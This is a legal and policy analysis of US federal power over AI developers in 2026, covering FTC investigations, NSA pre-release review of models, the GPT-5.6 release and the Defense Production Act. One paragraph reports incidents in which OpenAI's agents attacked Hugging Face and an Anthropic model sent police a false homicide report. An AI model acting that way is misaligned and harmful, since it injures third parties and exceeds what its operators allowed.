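The FTC continued to bring ordinary false-advertising cases. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in testing, the detector was only 53% accurate on general writing. Appointees of both parties have challenged measurable claims like this one, so a false claim about meeting a named security standard would be among the safer ones for the FTC to challenge.

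The FTC stretched the idea of a promise much further on 1 July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The FTC reasons that companies market their chatbots as helpful, so users expect the most accurate answers possible, and a developer that secretly steers answers toward other goals is probably deceiving them. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that the proposal identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer and ignores Supreme Court decisions on free speech. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that the government may not make itself the judge of truth. The proposal is also legally weak because it infers a sweeping promise of accuracy from the word "helpful". The FTC would have a much easier case against a developer that had stated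 a specific accuracy rate.

### The investigation of 2026

On 30 September 2026, one day after Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It also covers METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyze safety incidents, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

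The legal basis is Section 5. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes an inquiry into alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers. On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. With those documents, the FTC can compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as it would in the example of the model weights.

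On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Infobae reports that by 4 November the FTC had announced no legal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony. Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and lead to changes in the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

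The incidents that led to the investigation are hard to fit into consumer law. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. Neither victim was a member of the public who had relied on an advertisement. The FTC would need to show that a company misled its customers about safeguards, or that its agents injured consumers or were likely to injure them.

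Ferguson has focused on who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he compared an agent to a tool and said a developer could not blame the tool for following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan presents this as a shift from Ferguson's dissent in the Rytr case. The positions conflict less than that suggests, because Rytr's customers would have posted the fake reviews, while the AI developers ran these agents themselves. But even if a company is responsible for an agent, that does not establish that the agent injured a consumer.

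Zweifel-Keegan also thinks the FTC can enforce the White House accord. It could act if a signatory told customers that an outside auditor had checked its models when none had. The accord's terms are so loose that a case would probably depend on a more precise statement the company made later.

### How far the president can direct the FTC

Congress designed the FTC to be partly independent of the president. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the statute let a president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld that protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without claiming any of those grounds. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

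Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Court ruled against her by six votes to three, holding that the protection was unconstitutional and overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in federal court. The people who exercise that power must answer to the president, so he can dismiss them at will.

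A president can now fire a commissioner who refuses to open an investigation, drop a case or accept a settlement. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) calls at-will removal a powerful tool for imposing policy priorities. The agency may also have little internal disagreement left. Only two commissioners, Ferguson and Mark Meador, took part in a vote on 28 October 2026, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study*, and both are Republicans.

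Trump was giving the FTC instructions well before the ruling. In a February 2025 executive order, he told independent agencies, including the FTC, to submit significant regulations for White House review and to follow the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. His AI Action Plan in July 2025 called for a review of FTC orders that might burden AI innovation, and the agency canceled the Rytr order that December. In another executive order that month, he told the FTC's chairman to issue a policy statement on how the ban on deception applies to AI models. The proposal on accuracy followed in July 2026.

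*Slaughter* gave the president more control over the FTC but did not change what Section 5 prohibits. A president cannot order the agency to fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and his orders cannot substitute for evidence of consumer injury. Judges will still decide what "unfair" and "deceptive" mean. The Court also left open whether the president can directly remove officials appointed by the head of an agency. The Congressional Research Service notes that the ruling may affect administrative law judges, who hear many agency cases. It also notes that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners or a supermajority vote before the FTC acts.

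Presidential control may also make an investigation look political. Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny to continue, and Curi thought the demand for testimony from Anthropic's executives appeared to confirm this. The demand is weak evidence of that, since the FTC says people at other companies received demands too.

FTC chairman Ferguson also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which makes the FTC's pressure harder to separate from the White House's. In October, the task force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix security incidents immediately, according to Curi. A task force cannot create a binding duty without a statute, but a company under FTC investigation has good reason to cooperate with the agency's chairman. A president can also use control of the FTC to protect companies. The FTC finalized Rytr's consent order in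 December 2024, and the order lasted about a year.

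## Government review of AI models before release

The FTC usually acts after a company has made a claim and sold a product. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order meant to let the government examine some AI models before their developers release them. The immediate cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic announced in April and withheld from the public because it was good at finding security flaws. In early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described the White House as preparing to become a gatekeeper for such models, 15 months after Trump set out to free AI from government constraints.

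### The process in the June order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

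The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies. The director must consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that this leaves the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks than a civilian standards office would. The threshold is secret, so a developer may not know whether its next model will qualify until it asks.

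A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the date it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners". News reports often incorrectly describe this period as the 30 days before public release. The developer and the government choose the partners together, and the partners get early access so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

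The order does not define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners' early access can last. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* warns that a developer and the government could restrict a model to these partners indefinitely.

The NSA can test a model that is on sale without the developer's cooperation, but it can test a model that exists only on the developer's servers only if the developer grants access. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the order directs the agency to run its benchmark whether or not they cooperate, but this is true only of models the agency can already reach. The order also attaches no legal duty to the designation.

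### Why the order needs no statute

The order cites only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" as its authority and names no statute. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit system would have needed a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked a system that lacked one. The government can request models without a statute because the order instructs only the president's subordinates and developers hand over their models by agreement.

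Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause only stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for a licence, and section 3 could not have supplied that authority anyway. A White House official later described the order more broadly, as barring any such requirement, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by statute, so the Commerce Department could put export controls on Anthropic's models ten days later without contradicting the order's text. A developer could not sue to enforce the order, because it creates no rights against the government.

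The White House had considered stronger versions. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting top AI executives to the signing. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials had fought for weeks over how restrictive and how mandatory the program should be. Just Security cites press reports that cutting the access period from 90 days to 30 was critical in winning over skeptical companies. The website Tech Jacks Solutions describes the original 90-day review as mandatory. Axios' account is consistent with that but does not confirm it.

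The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) presented the final version as a compromise that gave the government an "early look" at powerful models without a licensing regime. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a workable mandatory system would also need the classified benchmark. If Congress later wanted to require review, the NSA would already have a way to decide which models to cover.

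### The release of GPT-5.6

In late June, before this process was ready, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to delay the wider release of its next model, GPT-5.6, and limit it to a small group of partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on 24 June with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted all the relevant parts of government to have tested and approved it.

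OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, and about 20 companies took part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them, but OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said only that the company had "shared" the participants' names with the government. Approval would have given officials a veto, whereas OpenAI chose its own customers if it only reported the names.

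OpenAI said it had agreed because a short preview was "the strongest path to broader availability", but it objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default. It also defended the model, saying that in tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the most capable version had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people may use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. But Altman wrote publicly that the company had been planning an open launch.

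CAISI, which already had a testing agreement with OpenAI, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released GPT-5.6 widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official objected to the term, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

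### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the order's voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the final version with a wider group of companies the next day. The administration chose not to publish the framework, which the order did not classify, although it did classify the benchmark. Fortune (2026) reported that companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

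Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't explain either of those terms. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log everyone who used it. Several officials would share the review instead of a single office running it, and they encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form.

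The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is a serious gap because an early check matters more for open models. If a danger appears after release, a developer can withdraw a closed model but cannot recall published weights. The exclusion also helps some of the developers Washington worries about most, since many of the best open models are Chinese. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), a source says the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have little reason to seek.

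By September, companies still did not know whom to contact, who would review their models or exactly which models the framework covered. A source in Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) said the definition of covered models amounted to telling developers "you know what I mean". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that groups on the left and right want the White House to publish them. The White House had not published them by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments.

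CAISI, which does the civilian testing, has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research, according to N+'s *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad*, which carries Associated Press reporting from autumn 2026. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said a White House office had recently asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could change or suppress CAISI's findings, though others think closer ties to the president might bring it more money. Outsiders cannot check whether a model's test results justified delaying its release.

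More information may come from Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies. From January, those leaders will be able to subpoena documents on the framework and the GPT-5.6 decision.

### Does this amount to licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case that the administration now performs the functions of a licensing agency. It was written by Adam Conner, who also wrote the October article. The center argues that the program is "voluntary" in name only, and that the administration sets the standards, decides who gets early access and determines when a model can go on sale. It sees the controls on Anthropic's models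 as an "implicit threat" to every other developer, because OpenAI accepted a limited release only two weeks later.

Some people on the right reached the same conclusion earlier. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and said events had proved this right. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models the government would approve.

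The center's account of OpenAI's motives is plausible, but the timing does not prove it. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials since about late May, before the controls on Anthropic. It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. Just Security quotes an OpenAI executive who told Politico that the company would push for mandatory evaluations because no single developer should make such decisions alone. OpenAI might therefore have accepted an informal review willingly, even if it disliked the terms.

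The administration can also point out that nothing in the order penalizes a developer for releasing a model without review. That is a real legal difference from a licence. But OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready, officials asked it to wait, and the wide release came after their tests, so "de facto licensing" is a fair description of that release on the evidence so far. It is less certain that the term describes how officials treat developers in general, because nobody outside the process can see how they have treated others since August.

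A formal licence would at least give developers some protection. Under the voluntary process, OpenAI had no published criteria to meet and no formal way to appeal. The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November, is an example of how a licence might work. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But the NSA would have 30 days for its review, with one possible 30-day extension, and a developer could release its model if the government missed the deadline. The act would also extend the review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

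This much discretion makes favoritism easy to hide. The Center for American Progress imagines the government giving one political party's national committee early access to a model before an election but not the other's, or delaying one company's model while letting through that of a rival in which the president's family has invested. Just Security worries that favoritism would benefit the leading developers, which could help choose the trusted partners and shut out smaller competitors. Neither gives an example of favoritism under the framework.

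The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the September accord's flexibility but objects that companies still do not know when the government can intervene, on what grounds, or with which tools. The same uncertainty affected GPT-5.6. Companies that cannot predict an intervention have more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

The Center for American Progress wants the government to keep the power to stop a dangerous model. It accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and proposes that Congress allow temporary restrictions subject to public disclosure and court review.

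### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court considered how far officials can press private companies in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurers and banks. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, she publicly urged those companies to consider the risks of doing business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she had also privately told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

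All nine justices held that the NRA could proceed with its First Amendment claim. An official may criticize a group and try to persuade companies to avoid it, but may not threaten them with government action to punish or suppress its speech. The Court decided only whether the alleged conduct, if it occurred, would break the law. In 2025 an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

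Courts look at the whole context to decide whether an official persuaded or coerced a company. They consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned any consequences. No single factor decides the case, and a threat can be implied.

These factors point in different directions for GPT-5.6. By all public accounts, the White House offices asked rather than ordered, and nobody has reported that an official mentioned a penalty. Neither office has the power to ban a model. But Lutnick's department had shown two weeks earlier that it could force one off the market, and he spoke to Altman two days before the preview. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", which suggests reluctance but not necessarily fear. A court would want to know what Lutnick said and what OpenAI's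 executives thought would happen if they refused. If he offered to spare GPT-5.6 from export controls in return for a limited launch, the exchange would look much like the one alleged against Vullo.

Even then, to rely on *Vullo*, OpenAI would have to show that the government was targeting speech. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech, and the administration would say that it was worried about hacking, not the views the model might express. *Vullo* would apply much more clearly if officials demanded political changes to a model's answers before its release. The Center for American Progress fears that this could happen in secret.

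Without a speech claim, a developer could argue that an agency had imposed a binding requirement that no statute authorized, much as the steel companies did in 1952. It would first have to persuade a judge that the requirement existed, which is difficult when the only evidence is a conversation and the White House says the company was free to refuse.

Developers may also prefer not to sue an administration they will have to approach again with their next model. In *Vullo*, the insurers settled with the regulator, and the NRA sued after losing its business partners. The customers who waited 13 days for GPT-5.6 had much less reason to sue than the NRA did.

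## The Defense Production Act

Under the June order, officials can ask developers for early access to their models but cannot require it. A president who wanted to require it would probably look first to the Defense Production Act (DPA). The act applies even to American companies with no foreign ties, most of its powers need no declared emergency, and President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their safety tests.

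Congress passed the DPA in the first months of the Korean War to get weapons and materials made quickly. Congress let four of the act's seven original titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. One of the four authorized the president to requisition property and included the procedure that Truman's lawyers had called too cumbersome in the steel case. Title I, which survives, lets the president give orders to companies. Title VII lets him demand information from them and approve agreements among them. Title III only lets him fund them, mostly through loans and promises to buy. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would spend $150 million under the act to raise gasoline and diesel output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*.

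These powers depend on the phrase "national defense", which the act now defines to include energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) objects that presidents of both parties have used "an ever-expanding definition" to subsidize favored industries, though Congress wrote much of the expansion into the statute. An AI company would therefore struggle to argue that its models have nothing to do with national defense, particularly if they can be used to attack power grids or help the military.

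### In force until 11 December

The DPA was in force in early December 2026, but its main powers were due to expire on 11 December. Those powers have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, first from October 1990 to August 1991 and again when Congress missed a deadline of 30 September 2025. A law passed in November 2025 revived them until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). The annual defense bill then extended them to 30 September 2026, according to the 2026 update of that report.

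The current date comes from one sentence in a stopgap funding law, which the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, and it took effect when the president signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

Congress had not decided the act's future by 3 December, when the law firm Akin published *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The White House budget office had asked for another stopgap spending bill, lasting until 31 March 2027, and the annual defense bill was also unfinished. Either bill could extend the act again, as Congress has used both kinds to do so in the past 13 months. A separate bill would extend the act by five years and amend it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

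Parts of the Act would remain in force after a lapse. Agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over a company's other work, but they could arguably keep placing priority orders under contracts they had already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A few sections have no expiry date, including section 708, on voluntary agreements, and the section that authorizes the government's review of foreign investment.

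It is less clear whether section 705, on compulsory information, would survive a lapse of the act. Its text allows the president to collect information while the act is in effect and for two years afterwards. But the Congressional Research Service does not list it among the permanent sections, and the president can collect information only to administer the act, so after a lapse a company could argue that little was left to administer.

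### Voluntary agreements with antitrust protection

Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 gives them a defense in court if they act under a government-approved agreement. The president must first find that there may be a direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs. Officials can then invite companies to draft an agreement. Before it takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Government officials sponsor the agreement and attend the meetings, and it normally expires after five years.

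Section 708 can cover any industry, but joining an agreement is voluntary, and a company that declines faces no penalty. A company that joins has no antitrust defense for conduct outside the agreement's scope.

The government has used such agreements to arrange for commercial ships and tankers to carry military cargo in a crisis. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set one up so that medical suppliers could coordinate during the pandemic. Trump began a new round on 11 June 2026 with a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The finding quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains* closely follows the wording of section 708. Days later, Pentagon official Michael Cadenazzi said he wanted suppliers to "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on supply-chain problems (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon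 aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

Section 708 would suit the companies that signed the White House accord in September, whose meetings to draft joint standards may raise antitrust concerns. An approved agreement could protect their work on a standard for securing model weights or testing for cyber capabilities. It would not protect conversations that predate it. A pact to delay training would be harder to approve than a security standard, because the attorney general would have to explain why national defense required American companies to build AI more slowly.

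### Compulsory information

Section 705 is the part of the DPA that the government has used on AI developers. It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise." He can require reports, demand records, inspect property and take sworn testimony. Congress has specified that this authority covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

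The act sets a low threshold for requiring information, which need only be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the act, a decision the text leaves to the president. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure that no agency already has adequate data. A person who willfully refuses to answer risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and general sentencing law allows higher fines for companies. The fine would matter little to a leading AI developer, but the prison term might worry the executive who decided not to reply. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

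The Commerce Department regularly uses section 705 to survey industries. In 2011 it asked telecommunications carriers about foreign-made equipment in their networks and whether they had found suspicious hardware, so there is precedent for asking about security as well as production. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America reported that the Commerce Department and the Pentagon were surveying about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) for defense. The survey probably relies on section 705.

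Under the June order, the National Security Agency can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. Government lawyers could argue that the power to inspect property under section 705 of the DPA allows testing without consent, because a model on a company's servers is property and running a benchmark on it is an inspection. This argument is untested. It fits the wording of section 705 reasonably well, but a court would ask which DPA program needed the results. Even if the government won, it could examine the model but would gain no power to stop its release.

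### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting reports from AI developers. It covered companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could pose serious security risks, and companies that showed an intent to develop one. They had to report on:

- current and planned training, including how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
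- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report any tests they had run on certain dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself, influence real or virtual events, find and exploit software flaws, or help people without state backing make biological weapons. The order did not require companies to run those tests or meet any safety standard.

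The order set its thresholds by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it was 10^23, a thousandth as many. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots, so they would have fallen below the general threshold. The Commerce Department could replace both default figures.

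Anyone who acquired or built a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. A cluster counted if its machines sat in one data center, had fast connections and could together, in theory, perform 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that speed would take about 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips then used for training, running at their standard precision.

At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real training runs use only part of that speed, and at 40% the run would take about 29 days. The cluster would reach the biological threshold in 1,000 seconds at full speed, or just under 17 minutes.

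These times are short enough that a developer can start and finish a covered training run between two quarterly reports if the reports describe only what companies have already done. The Commerce Department's proposed rule of September 2024 dealt with this by covering plans as well. Each quarter, a company would have told the department whether it had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquired a cluster above 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal had no separate trigger for biological models, although the order's lower threshold for them still stood. The department expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

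In January 2024, before the Commerce Department proposed this rule, the White House announced that the department had already used the DPA to compel developers to share information, including safety test results. The 2024 rule would have required such reports on a regular schedule. The department had not finalized it when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025.

The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change section 705. President Obama had already delegated the power to carry out industry studies to the Commerce Department in a 2012 order, so while the DPA is in force, the department could send AI developers a new survey without another executive order on AI. Any new rule would need a better way to choose which models it covers than a fixed number of operations, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing.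 The classified benchmark in Trump's June order avoids that problem by measuring what a model can do, but so far it covers only cyberattacks.

### Whether section 705 supports standing reports on safety tests

No court has ruled on Biden's use of section 705, because no company sued. The main public challenge came in March 2024, at a House oversight subcommittee hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Republicans and witnesses from free-market groups objected that the administration had used a law for wartime production to regulate software.

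The critics' best argument is that the information has little to do with the DPA's purpose. Section 705 serves the rest of the DPA, which is about getting goods and services to the people who defend the country. A survey of chip factories helps officials decide whether to fund a new one, but it is harder to name a DPA decision that depends on whether a chatbot gives a terrorist useful advice. That question is about the harm a product might do to the public, and Congress usually assigns such questions to a regulator under a separate law. The critics could add that permanent reporting by named companies looks more like supervision than an industry study.

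Critics have also complained that Biden used emergency powers without an emergency. This objection is weaker, since section 705 does not require one.

In the 2024 proposed rule, the government argued that the Pentagon and its contractors want to build AI models into their systems, so they need to know which companies can supply them, whether the models are reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. A model that fails under attack is poorly suited to military use, and red-team tests measure whether it does. The act's definition of national defense also includes protecting critical infrastructure, so a model's ability to hack power stations is relevant even if the Pentagon never buys the model.

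The statute's text supports requiring repeated reports better than the critics acknowledge. It mentions regulations and reports, and a regulation normally lasts longer than a single survey. It also expressly gives the president discretion, and the Supreme Court said in *Loper Bright* that judges should respect such discretion within its limits. The major questions doctrine would be a weak basis for challenging the rule, which would affect at most 15 companies and would not require them to change any product.

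The legal risk depends mostly on what the government asks about. Questions about training plans, computing power and the security of model weights fit section 705 well, because they concern the strength of an industry the military relies on. The government could defend requests for test results on cyberattacks and biological weapons as serving homeland security and infrastructure protection. A demand for test results on political bias or children's safety would probably fail, because officials could not easily connect them to defense. The Biden rule mostly covered subjects that are easier to defend, although its questions about models influencing "virtual events" came close to the limit of what section 705 allows.

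A developer challenging a new rule under the DPA would have fewer procedural arguments than usual, because section 709 exempts such rules from the Administrative Procedure Act's normal rulemaking requirements. Section 709 does require at least 30 days for public comment, but the president can waive this in urgent cases. Courts can still decide whether a rule goes beyond the DPA.

### Surveying DNA synthesis providers

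Section 705 could also cover companies that make DNA to order. It applies to "any person", and synthetic DNA is used to develop vaccines and to research defenses against biological attack. The case for surveying these companies is at least as strong as the case for surveying AI developers, because the government would be studying a physical supply that it would need in an outbreak.

The government could use the survey to ask each provider how many orders it screens, which sequences of concern it checks for, how it verifies customers and how it handles suspicious orders. It could ask makers of benchtop synthesizers how many machines they have sold and whether the machines block dangerous sequences. The survey could also cover providers that sell only to private companies.

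But section 705 only lets the government require companies to provide information. If the survey showed that a quarter of providers never check their customers, the Commerce Department could ask those companies follow-up questions and prosecute an executive who willfully refused to answer. It would need authority from another statute to order them to start checking.

Publicity would be a limited substitute because the DPA restricts the release of information that the president considers confidential. A report would probably describe the industry as a whole without naming the providers that fail to screen. Congress could still use the report's figures to write a law, and agencies could use them to decide where to attach conditions to federal funding.

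### Priority and allocation orders

Title I contains the DPA's strongest powers. The president can require a company to accept defense contracts and perform them before its other work, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities among users. He can issue these orders when he judges them necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense, and they can reach anyone he finds capable of doing the work. Willful disobedience carries the same penalties as under section 705, up to $10,000 and a year in prison. A company that obeys is protected from damages if doing so causes it to break a contract with another customer.

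The Defense Department has estimated that it places about 300,000 priority orders a year, mostly with companies that already sell to it. If an AI developer were short of computing power, such an order would put the government's requests ahead of other customers' without changing the model.

The government has used its broader powers much less. During the Korean War it rationed metals such as copper and aluminum between military and civilian users. In January 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used Title I to keep natural gas flowing to a California utility that suppliers feared could not pay. In the pandemic, both the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies.

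The act lets the president control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only after finding that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips could meet that test in a shortage. A trained model would not fit the test well, because its owner can copy it at almost no cost.

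### Forcing a developer to change its model or terms

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, which would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The next day, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguished two demands the government might make. It could demand the existing model without the contract terms that forbid those uses, or demand that Anthropic retrain the model to remove its built-in restrictions.

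The difference matters because it is unclear whether Title I can force a company to supply something it does not already make. Homeland security agencies have said that it can. James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, thinks Congress would have stated this power clearly if it had meant to grant it. The Commerce Department's regulations partly support his view, since they let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply unless the department directs otherwise.

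The pandemic provides a partial precedent. In March 2020 Trump directed his health secretary to use the DPA on General Motors, which had never made ventilators, and in April the company received a contract for 30,000 of them. But General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a specialist manufacturer, so it had no reason to test whether it could refuse.

If the government demanded a change in contract terms, it would argue that the model is the same product with the same weights and that only the conditions of sale would differ. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells no version without them. The regulations also help Anthropic, because they normally let a company reject a buyer who will not meet its regular terms. The government's best answer is the allocation power, which lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions"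 as he considers necessary. Rozenshtein thinks this broad wording arguably favors the government, though he quotes another lawyer as saying that neither side has "a slam dunk".

The government's position on terms may be slightly weaker than that. Allocation has historically meant dividing a limited supply among users, and Anthropic could sell the Pentagon as much access as the Pentagon wanted on Anthropic's usual terms. If "conditions" includes removing any restriction a seller places on its product, the president could rewrite contracts across the economy for reasons that have little to do with shortage or production. A court concerned about the major questions doctrine would notice that, though it might also hesitate to overrule the military's judgment about what it needs.

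Forced retraining would be harder to defend, because the result looks like a new product. The government could point to the DPA's definition of services, which includes developing critical technology. Anthropic could cite a 2016 case in which a federal magistrate judge refused to make Apple help the government unlock an iPhone. That comparison is imperfect because the government relied on a general law that lets courts issue orders, whereas the DPA expressly lets the president compel companies to perform contracts. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech problem if courts treat the choice of a model's values as expression, which the Supreme Court has not decided.

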